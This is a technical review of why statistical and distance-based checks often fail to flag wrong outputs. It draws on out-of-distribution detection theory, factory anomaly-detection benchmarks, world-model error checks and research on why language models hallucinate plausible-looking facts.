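The bound is less restrictive for complete texts than it may seem. On a given day and under a fixed standard, an unambiguous question-and-answer pair is either right or wrong, so the TV between correct and wrong pairs is 1. The TV between their vectors is also 1 if every pair has its own vector. But a rule that used this separation would amount to a list of the exact vectors of wrong pairs. In practice, the overlap that matters is in the features that a check can learn from a limited sample.

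The bound also describes an average over all outputs. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes a related point about tools that look for machine-written essays. Honest writing varies between students, and nobody knows each student's distribution. A check on model outputs may have the same problem. It could flag 5% of correct answers overall but a much larger share of those on a specialist subject.

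Chakraborty and colleagues found that judging many samples at once can overcome a small TV. Their example is a social media account whose posts are written either all by a person or all by a bot. As the number of posts grows, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the four-group example described such accounts, about 85 independent posts would be enough to reduce the sum of the false positive and miss rates to about 5%.

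This doesn't easily apply to errors, because a model's outputs are a mix of right and wrong. A large batch may show that the error rate has risen without showing which outputs are wrong.

### Every score has blind spots

The bounds so far concern one particular population of wrong outputs. A distribution-based check is built without information about that population, and its operator hopes it will work against whatever errors turn up. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no check based on a score computed from a single output can work against every population of errors, even with exact knowledge of the normal distribution P. For every such score, there are other distributions on which the catch rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold.

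The proof relies on the score assigning the same value to many different outputs, as happens when it reduces a long vector to one number. One can then build a foreign distribution that keeps the frequency of every score value but changes which outputs produce it. Zhang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which P is a standard Gaussian and the score is log density, which here depends only on distance from the centre. They move every point to the diagonal line without changing that distance, so (0.2, 1.4) goes to (1, 1). The points now lie on one line, which is obvious in a plot, but the distribution of scores has not changed.

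A score that measured distance from the diagonal would detect this change but miss others. Combining several scores can detect some changes that a single score would miss, but the combined score still maps many outputs to the same value.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that, with large enough batches, the typicality test detects any foreign distribution except one whose typical set lies inside the model's own. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give an example for a Gaussian reference population. They fill a long vector by repeating the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2. The average squared entry is exactly 1, the value expected for a standard Gaussian vector, so the vector passes the typicality test. A test for correlation between entries detects the repetition.

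Real images can produce the same problem. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR images scored as more typical than new photographs of faces, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR images and passed the faces. In another experiment, they trained a model on pictures of clothing and compared the typicality test with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how similar new images are to the training images. The table gives the share of ten-image batches that each test flagged.

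| Test | Clothing | Handwritten digits | Printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 4% | 100% | 1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 5% | 27% | 100% |

The printed letters were easy to detect from the images, but the model's likelihoods had lost the difference.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues proves that undetectable distributions exist, but it doesn't prove that a model's errors follow one. The capital-city quiz does show, however, that an undetectable distribution can consist of ordinary mistakes.

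### Density depends on the encoding

The earlier example of square tiles showed that a likelihood score can change when an engineer records area instead of side length. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved how far this effect can go in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not depend on which of two equivalent encodings it uses. Density scores violate this principle because even an invertible re-encoding, which loses no information, lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together, as described by the change-of-variables formula used in normalizing flows.

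In a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at 0 is 90 times the density at 3, so a density score rates 3 as far more suspicious. Replacing every value with the share of the population below it turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.9987. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a density score nor a typicality test can distinguish the two points.

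Le Lan and Dinh prove that a re-encoding can rank the points by density in almost any order, including the reverse of the original. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Requiring the vectors to follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't fix the problem.

Their most concrete example is an image made almost entirely of black pixels in slightly different shades, with a few white ones. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer than black ones, but the black shades fill a region of colour space a thousand times larger, so the two densities are equal. A density score passes the white pixels, which most people would call anomalies, and flags one shade of dark grey.

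The proofs assume continuous data and a density above zero everywhere. They don't apply directly to text, which is discrete, but they are relevant to densities fitted to hidden states. Different layers of a network encode the same input differently, and an output can be unusual by its density score at one layer but not at another. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when a re-encoding only rotates, stretches or shifts the space, but neural network layers also transform it nonlinearly, which can change the distance.

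Zhang and colleagues object to the assumption that the density is above zero everywhere. They think house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, so their density should be exactly zero, and no re-encoding can raise it. They attribute the famous failures to small errors in the models. In one example, a million normal items are equally likely, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign items. The model still produces normal items 99% of the time, but each foreign item is now slightly more likely than each normal one. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even a little noise in the images makes every density positive, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption is untestable.

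The disagreement matters less for correctness than for images. Even if a perfect model of true statements would assign false ones zero probability, building that model would require knowing which statements are true.

### Likelihood ratios

Researchers who defend statistical detection can reply that these results count against scores built from one population, and that a check should compare two. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue for the likelihood ratio:

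LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The likelihood ratio compares p_in, the density of normal data, with p_out, the density of the data to detect. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has a higher detection rate than a threshold on this ratio at the same false positive rate. Re-encoding the data doesn't change the ratio, because both densities change by the same factor.

A likelihood ratio test can catch far more foreign data than a distance check with the same false positive rate. Suppose normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign data follow a Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. A distance check with a 5% false positive rate flags values more than 1.96 from 0 and catches practically none of the foreign data. The ratio of foreign to normal likelihood is highest at 0, so a ratio test with the same false positive rate flags values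 within about 0.063 of 0 and catches 47% of the foreign data.

If p_out describes wrong outputs and p_in correct ones, the ratio can also be combined with the overall error rate to give the probability that an output is wrong. When 5% of outputs are wrong, an output that is five times as likely under p_out as under p_in has a 21% chance of being wrong. A distance alone can't give this probability because it doesn't show how often wrong outputs lie equally far away.

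The argument is sound, but someone has to choose p_out, the distribution of foreign data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that using likelihood alone is equivalent to assuming that foreign data are spread uniformly, and that any other choice of p_out depends on a person's judgement of what foreign data look like. Engineers have used general image collections, perturbed training data and file compressors as stand-ins. These may be reasonable for foreign images, but none describes false answers. Relative Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation when its background population is general web text, because it then tests whether an output resembles web text more than it resembles the reference data.

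A stand-in that works for one kind of foreign data can fail for another. Wang and colleagues tested a ratio based on an image compressor, which separated faces from house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00. But when the normal data was TinyImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, and the foreign data was CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.39, worse than chance. Zhang and Wischik themselves say it is an open question how well such stand-ins generalise.

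For a correctness check, the most direct way to specify p_out is to collect wrong outputs and label them. This gives up the main advantage of distribution-based checks, which is that they need no examples of errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) show that a detector cannot, in general, learn to identify errors from correct examples alone, however many it has.

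In this setup, each possible world is a set of true statements. The detector has the list of possible worlds and receives an endless sequence of true statements from the actual one. It can also query the language model, and it must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the language model ever produces a falsehood.

Suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model can produce every one of them. Either all the statements are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The detector is shown examples of true statements. If the examples keep repeating statements 1 to 100, the detector must eventually conclude that the model produces falsehoods, since otherwise it would fail in the case where only those 100 are true. Statement 101 is then added to the examples, which stay within 1 to 101 until the detector reaches the same conclusion again. Then 102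 is added, and so on forever. If all the statements are in fact true, the detector keeps returning to the wrong conclusion and never settles on the right one.

Labelled falsehoods remove the difficulty. The detector can assume that the model is accurate until it meets a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection with labelled examples of both kinds is possible for every countable list of worlds. (They cite the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a case where correct examples are not enough, but this appears to be a slip, because the smallest example eventually identifies the set.)

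Both results concern what a detector can do with unlimited time. They don't account for prompts, and they apply to a model's whole set of possible outputs rather than single answers, so they don't rule out a check that catches most errors in practice. The positive result also doesn't guarantee that a modest number of labels will be enough. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) examined detectors trained on labelled hidden states and found that the leading method's performance on one well-known dataset was largely due to a spurious correlation in the data.

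### Errors that do lie far away

Errors can still be atypical, and a distance score can catch such errors without any labelled examples of them. For instance, a model that has no information about a person may have an unusual hidden state when it gives a wrong birthplace, and a damaged camera may produce images unlike any in the reference population.

Suppose half of a system's errors fall where correct outputs never do, and the other half are distributed exactly like correct outputs. The TV between errors and correct outputs is then 0.5. A good check with a 5% false positive rate catches all of the first half and 5% of the second, or 52.5% of errors overall. Its AUROC of 0.75 could easily be mistaken for moderate skill at detecting errors in general, although the check is perfect on the first half and no better than chance on the second. An operator can discover this difference only by measuring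 the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

The proportions can also change over time, since optimising outputs against a known score can make errors more typical.

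## Examples from image classification, factory inspection and simulated environments

Training a network to produce typical outputs can make its errors look typical too. An early example comes from MRI, which can record the same slice of a brain in several modes that show tissue differently. Researchers have trained networks to translate images from one mode into another. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that such a network can remove a tumour from an image or add one that the patient doesn't have.

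Their main example was CycleGAN, a method that trains a translator f together with a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator learns to tell translated images from real images in the target mode. For each source image a, training adjusts the translator to minimise

−log D(f(a)) + |g(f(a)) − a|

D(f(a)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the translation is a real target image, and g is a network that translates back to the source mode. The first term trains the translator to pass the discriminator, which acts as a kind of distribution-based check. The second term is meant to keep the translation faithful to its source, but the translator can satisfy it by encoding the missing details in ways that a doctor wouldn't notice.

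Cohen and colleagues worked with synthetic brain scans, half of which showed tumours. They trained eleven CycleGANs, each with a different share of tumour images in the target collection, from 0% to 100%, and then translated 300 new scans. The network trained on only healthy target images removed tumours, and the one trained on only tumour images added them. Between these extremes, the share of translated scans that appeared to show a tumour rose with the share in the target collection. A small classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, labelled the scans, so these diagnoses are approximate, but the added and missing tumours are also visible in the images.

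In this task, a correct output is one that is faithful to its source. A scan of a healthy brain is an ordinary image, and it is wrong only because this patient has a tumour. Comparing it with the target collection would repeat a comparison it already passed in training. Of the networks Cohen and colleagues tested, the one that distorted diagnoses least learned from pairs of scans of the same brain and minimised the pixel difference from the true target scan. But it also mistranslated tumours when its training pairs contained none.

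### Differences that a classifier never learned

A classifier's errors can look statistically typical even when nothing has optimized them to look that way, because its representation may omit the feature that would reveal them. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks correctly labelled 95% of new images from those classes. It had no "dog" label, so every label it gave to a dog was false, yet Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at flagging the dogs.

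A better score might have distinguished ImageNet pictures from foreign ones more accurately using the same vectors. To estimate how much more accurately, Li and colleagues used what they call an oracle. They collected the final hidden states of classifiers trained on ImageNet, for both ImageNet pictures and foreign ones. They then trained a linear classifier on labeled examples from both groups and tested it on new pictures from the same groups. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and its training looks for the weights that best separate the groups. Operators can't do this in practice because it requires examples of the images the check is supposed to catch.

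If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the hidden states probably contain little information that could distinguish them. One of the foreign collections, ImageNet-OOD, consists of pictures from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. The oracle's AUROC on this collection was still below 0.95 for the largest of twelve models, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the remaining error irreducible, because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary between the groups, and a curved one might separate them better. For example, a distance score would separate them better if the foreign vectors surrounded the familiar ones. In these tests, though, the best of six published scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

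The distance score performed poorly partly because it included irrelevant directions. Suppose a hidden state has 512 independent entries, each with variance 1 in the reference population, and foreign images differ from normal ones by three standard deviations in a single entry. Mahalanobis distance computed on that entry alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Over all 512 entries, the squared distance of a normal image has a standard deviation of 32, while the shift in foreign images adds only 9 on average, so the AUROC drops to 0.58.

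Li and colleagues measured this effect on real hidden states. They reduced the vectors to between 32 and 256 directions, keeping whichever number worked best for the foreign images being tested. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice of directions did not carry over to other foreign images. For one model, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect photographs of textures or of plants and animals. So an operator who doesn't know what kind of foreign image will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

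Describing the reference population more accurately doesn't solve this problem and can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. Each step made the description of ImageNet less accurate but raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. In the earlier comparison of safe and toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had performed much better than Euclidean distance.

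The right level of detail also depends on what the operator wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of photographs covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that represents breeds accurately would rate almost any dog as far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help an operator who wants to detect pictures of other animals.

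### Distance compared with confidence

Classifiers also mislabel ordinary images, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether distance could be used to find these errors. Its classifier learned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, including cats and dogs, and mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test pictures. It still confused cats and dogs most often, labelling 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs.

The distance score measured how far an image's final hidden state was from the average for the class the network predicted. Gogulapati compared it with a score based on the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and with a combination of distance, confidence and entropy.

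| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 least suspicious pictures | Errors among the 1,000 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 425 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 247 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | 422 |

Mislabelled pictures lay farther from their class average than correctly labelled ones did (0.714 against 0.558 on average), but confidence was better than distance at identifying them. Rejecting the 1,000 pictures farthest from their class average catches 35% of the mislabelled pictures and wrongly rejects 8% of the correct ones, while rejecting the 1,000 with the lowest confidence catches 60% and wrongly rejects 6%.

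Adding distance to the confidence scores made the ranking worse. One possible reason, which Gogulapati suggests but did not test, is that the network was nearly certain about most pictures, so their confidence scores differed only slightly and random variation in distance could easily change their order.

A weaker ranking also limits how many answers an operator can accept with a guaranteed limit on errors. Gogulapati used labelled pictures to choose thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. With 1,000 labelled pictures, the confidence score accepted 85% of the test set and the distance score accepted 62%. With 250 labelled pictures, the confidence score accepted 71%, and no threshold on the distance score met the requirement.

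The distance score in this experiment scaled each entry of the hidden state separately and ignored correlations between entries. Gogulapati did not test Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. The results also come from a single training run on one dataset, so they don't show that distance scores are generally worse.

### Normal parts in the wrong combination

In factory inspection, a product can be defective even though every part of it looks normal. The standard test of this problem is MVTec LOCO, a collection of photographs of five products. A detector learns only from pictures of correct products, and the test pictures contain two kinds of defect. Structural anomalies are local damage, such as scratches, dents and contamination. Logical anomalies break a rule about the product as a whole, for example because a part is missing or misplaced. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture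 Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) describes some of these rules. A box of pushpins must have exactly one pin in each of its 15 compartments, and the fruit pictured on a juice bottle must match the juice. Here, an output is correct if it follows the product's rules.

PatchCore is a distance check for such images. It divides each normal picture into small patches, uses a pretrained network to compute a vector for each patch, and stores a selection of these vectors. For a new picture, it measures each patch's distance to the nearest stored vector and derives an anomaly score from the largest distances. A scratch raises the score because its patch has no close match, but a missing screw in a bag of parts may not, because the remaining screws, nuts and plastic can all closely match stored patches.

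In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compiled the following AUROC figures from several publications for comparison. The last row is their own method.

| Method | What it compares with normal pictures | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | individual patches | 0.797 | 0.877 |
| SINBAD | how often different kinds of patch occur | 0.912 | 0.855 |
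| CSAD | parts found by a trained network | 0.967 | 0.940 |
| PSAD | parts found with the help of labelled examples | 0.981 | 0.916 |
| Calibrated Fusion | patches, their frequencies and counts of named objects | 0.890 | 0.959 |

PatchCore does worse on logical anomalies, as expected, but still far better than chance, probably because many rule violations also change how part of the image looks. For example, an empty compartment looks unlike anything in the normal pictures of pushpins.

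PatchCore does much worse on VID-AD, a newer collection of logical anomalies in ten scenes, photographed against different backgrounds, in low light and out of focus. *EviRef* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.503 for PatchCore, which is about chance. The distracting backgrounds can't be the main cause, because PatchCore scored 0.495 even on plain white. PaDiM, which fits a separate Gaussian to the patches at each location, averaged 0.376, so it usually scored a defective scene as more normal than a correct one.

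Some logical anomalies have no location. Sugawara and Imamura (2024), in *PUAD*, give the example of a breakfast box that should hold two oranges and an apple. If it holds three oranges, no particular orange is the wrong one. They examined EfficientAD, a detector that gives every location in a picture an anomaly value and uses the highest as the picture's score. EfficientAD had an average AUROC of 0.890 on MVTec LOCO but only 0.694 on the bags of screws.

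Sugawara and Imamura then averaged the network's vectors over the whole picture and added the Mahalanobis distance of this average to the score. Removing a screw shifts the average only slightly, but normal bags always contain the same parts, so even a slight shift can be unusual. The AUROC on the bags rose from 0.694 to 0.811. The new term was the same kind of distance that fails elsewhere, but it worked better here because the averaged vector reflects how many parts there are.

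EfficientAD also contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. Its designers added it specifically to catch logical anomalies. Sugawara and Imamura found that the autoencoder's reconstruction of a bag no longer showed screws, nuts and washers as separate objects, so they took their vectors from other parts of the system.

Relations between parts can also reveal a logical anomaly. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection*, compute the cosine similarity r between the vectors at two locations and compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same similarity in normal pictures:

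((r − μ) / σ)²

If two parts swap places, each may still look normal, but their similarities to the surrounding parts can change. On breakfast boxes, the only product tested, patch distance detected logical anomalies with an AUROC of 0.843. A score that combined patches with relations between patches and between larger regions reached 0.928. Patch distance was still better at finding structural defects.

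### The costs of counting and relating parts

Methods that analyze the whole picture are somewhat more complex than PatchCore and somewhat less sensitive to local damage. SINBAD records how often each kind of patch occurs, but not where. This helps it detect many logical anomalies but makes it slightly worse than PatchCore at detecting structural ones. PSAD requires someone to label the parts in a few pictures of each product, and CSAD requires a separately trained segmentation network to divide each picture into parts.

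Calibrated Fusion avoids both by prompting a general-purpose segmentation model with object names, such as "screw" or "nut". It has the best result in the table for structural anomalies, but its AUROC for logical anomalies falls to 0.772 on the bags of screws, which contain many small, nearly identical parts that are hard to count.

Changes in lighting and camera position cause more serious errors. Efe and Temizel left some of the MVTec LOCO test pictures unchanged and darkened or zoomed out the others. Neither change affects whether a product is complete, but CSAD's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.681, and that of SALAD, another strong method, fell from 0.964 to 0.623. Many altered pictures of correct products got higher anomaly scores than the median unaltered picture of a defective one. Both methods compare new pictures with normal ones taken under a single lighting and camera position, so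 they scored dark pictures as if the products were defective.

Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier on normal pictures and artificial defects. To create the defects, a person describes the product's rules, a language model proposes ways to break them, and an image editor changes normal pictures accordingly. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.932 on unaltered pictures and 0.925 on the altered set, although it had not been trained on darkened or zoomed pictures. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in a factory. Their classifier may also miss defects that differ greatly from the artificial ones, just as an extra category trained on cups and skyscrapers failed to recognise hamsters.

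Labelling the parts of a picture can introduce an error that looks typical. The method by Huang and colleagues labels every region as a familiar part or as background, then checks the area of each part and the relations between parts. It has no label for an object that never appeared in the normal pictures, so it may label the object as a familiar part, and the areas and positions can then look normal. To catch such substitutions, Huang and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings of whole pictures.

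In one VID-AD scene, the colour of each rope must match the colour word printed on its label. A rope and its label can each look normal while contradicting each other. Huang and colleagues therefore added a step that reads the word and compares it with the rope, which is closer to a rule check than to a measure of distance. This step raised the method's average AUROC over all ten scenes from 0.889 to 0.921. Only the rope scene used it, so the AUROC there must have risen by about 0.32.

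### Predicted states that do not follow

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A robot's planning software can use one to try out actions before the robot takes them. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so an early error can make every later prediction wrong. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in Wall and PointMaze, two simple simulated environments in which an agent moves around obstacles.

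A prediction is correct here if it could follow from the current state and the action under the environment's real rules. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish two ways in which it can fail:

- An *unreachable state* could not follow from the current state under any action. For example, the agent may have passed through a wall.
- A *wrong action outcome* could follow from the current state, but only under a different action. For example, the agent may move left after a command to move right.

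They derive a check for each from Bayes' rule. For a current state z, an action a and a predicted next state ẑ,

p(ẑ | z, a) ∝ p(ẑ | z) · p(a | z, ẑ)

The first factor is the probability of the predicted state given the current one, whatever the action was. The second is the probability that this particular action caused the change.

MEND uses the first factor. It adds random noise to the next state in real transitions and trains a network to produce a vector pointing from the noisy state back towards the valid ones. For each prediction from the world model, the network produces a short vector if the predicted state resembles one that could come next, and a long vector if it is far from all of them. The score is the squared length of the vector. MEND's reference population therefore changes with the current state, because a position that is normal in one part of a maze may be unreachable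 from another.

Alrasheed and colleagues compared MEND with a single Gaussian density fitted to valid states. In Wall, MEND had an AUROC of 0.801 and the Gaussian 0.648. In PointMaze, the figures were 0.691 and 0.631. They attribute the weaker result in PointMaze to the agent's small size in the picture and the uncertainty of its next position. They describe the Gaussian as a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether MEND would beat a stronger distance check such as nearest neighbours.

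The result also depends on how Alrasheed and colleagues defined an incorrect prediction. They counted a prediction as incorrect if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions were incorrect by definition. This is a reasonable proxy in these environments because each action has only one possible outcome, and a large error suggests that the prediction missed it. The AUROC also remained stable when they changed the threshold. But the labels don't distinguish unreachable states from wrong action outcomes, so the detection rate for each is unknown.

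Their check for wrong action outcomes uses the second factor. A separate network estimates the action from the states before and after it, and the check compares this estimate with the action the agent took. Its AUROC in Wall was 0.490, about the same as guessing. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model also receives the action, so even its bad predictions usually match that action. If the command is to move one metre right, the world model may predict that the agent moves one metre right through a wall. The network then estimates the correct command from this impossible movement, so the check doesn't detect the error.

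Alrasheed and colleagues expect the action check to be more useful in environments that involve chance. It might also help when a world model largely ignores the action, a failure described in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang expose this failure by shuffling the actions among examples. If the model's prediction error barely changes, the model was making little use of the actions.

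### Errors along the set of valid states

MEND can also correct a prediction by moving it in the direction the network gives, towards the nearest valid state. This helps only with the part of the error that points away from the valid states.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can move up to three metres forward in one step. The chosen action should move it one metre forward, but the world model predicts two metres and places the agent half a metre inside the wall. A perfect correction would move the agent out of the wall but leave it two metres forward, because another action could have taken it there. The error would fall only from 1.12 metres to 1 metre. If the world model had predicted two metres forward without the collision, MEND would have had nothing to correct, and its score would not have indicated the error.

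The measured improvements were similarly modest. A single correction reduced the error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze, and it improved at least 98% of predictions. When Alrasheed and colleagues applied corrections throughout a longer sequence in Wall, the error reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

MEND was better at showing where a prediction had gone wrong. Its network produces a vector for each patch of the scene, and patches with long vectors tended to have large errors. This worked well even in PointMaze, where MEND was worse at deciding whether the whole prediction was wrong. Errors there were concentrated in a few patches, and in long sequences the fifth of the patches with the longest vectors contained more than 80% of the total error.

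The approach assumes that errors lie off the set of valid states. Alrasheed and colleagues believe this holds in Wall and PointMaze, but they warn that it may fail where a world model's errors stay close to valid states. For instance, a model of road traffic could predict that a car turns left at a junction when it actually turns right. The predicted scene would be possible, so its distance from the set of valid scenes would not reveal the error.

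Hansen and Wang's work also suggests that unusual states can predict errors. They trained a world model on simulated tasks ranging from robot control to Atari games, using a dataset with 427 hours of video, and argue that its errors concentrate in situations that were rare in the training data. One of their warning signals is how much the model's predictions of the same step differ when it generates them from different random noise. This signal and two others tracked the actual error on about 9,000 video sequences kept out of training. Fast motion also raised all three signals, so they divided each by the amount of motion in the scene.

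A rare situation can lead to a typical output. Hansen and Wang describe a world model that receives a picture of a maze with an unfamiliar layout. Its encoder and decoder, which compress and reconstruct each picture, may put the agent and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. The model then plans in the wrong maze. A check that compared the reconstruction with training pictures could easily pass it. Comparing the reconstruction with the original picture would reveal the changed walls.

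## Why language models produce errors that resemble facts

When a language model lacks information, it can fill the gap with material that resembles its training data, as the world model did with the unfamiliar maze. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to text that people have written, and the model then generates text to which it assigns high probability. A false statement can be as probable as a true one, so many of the model's errors look like ordinary facts.

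*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was a real calendar date in the requested format, so a reader could not tell from any one answer that it was wrong.

### From classifying statements to generating them

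Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would produce errors that resemble facts even if their training text contained no false statements. Their argument concerns base models, which have completed only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that does this badly will generate errors.

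To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and set the model an imaginary test. Half of the test items come from the training text, which is entirely valid by assumption. The other half are errors drawn at random from E. The model takes the test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

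err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. When the model answers questions, this becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
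- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that those statements have in the training text.

The factor of 2 arises because each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model accepts an error only if it gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

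The model can also fail the test by rejecting valid statements. Suppose these rejected statements make up 20% of the training text and δ is 0. The model must then put 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% goes to errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the training text, and training adjusts the model to improve that fit.

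Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays, and every such question in the training text is followed by a date. The model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people in the questions and has no information about the other 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

For an unknown person, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the correct date along with the wrong ones. Correct dates for unknown people make up 10% of the test, which means that err_iiv is 0.1. The model's probabilities above the threshold match the training text, so δ is 0 and

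err ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, just above this minimum.

These errors are hard to detect from the text alone. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the guessed dates have the same distribution as the correct ones, so a check that receives only the dates has an AUROC of 0.5, as with the reassigned capitals. Adding the person's name doesn't help unless the check has information about that person's birthday.

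### Facts seen once in training

Nobody can directly count the facts that training text leaves out, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a small collection of text mentions birthdays ten times, with five mentions of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two other people's. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will concern somebody new.

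This share is called the singleton rate, sr. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The third term allows for chance in the estimate and matters unless the training set is large. In this example, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% with a million training examples, but rises to 18% with 100 million.

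A model can recall the facts it saw only once and make its errors elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues also describe an ideal calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only about people who do not appear there. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the minimum error rate set by the theorem could not be much higher.

Errors can also arise where a pattern exists but the model can't represent it. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back. If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", at least half its completions will be wrong, though all may be common phrases.

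Newer models have similar limitations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

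### Guessing and abstaining

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example answered "I don't know" about every unknown person, its error rate would fall to zero. It would then give a high probability to "I don't know" where the training text had dates, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the inequality would still hold. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and abstain from everything else.

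Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, partly to reduce false statements, and this post-training could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage abstaining. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

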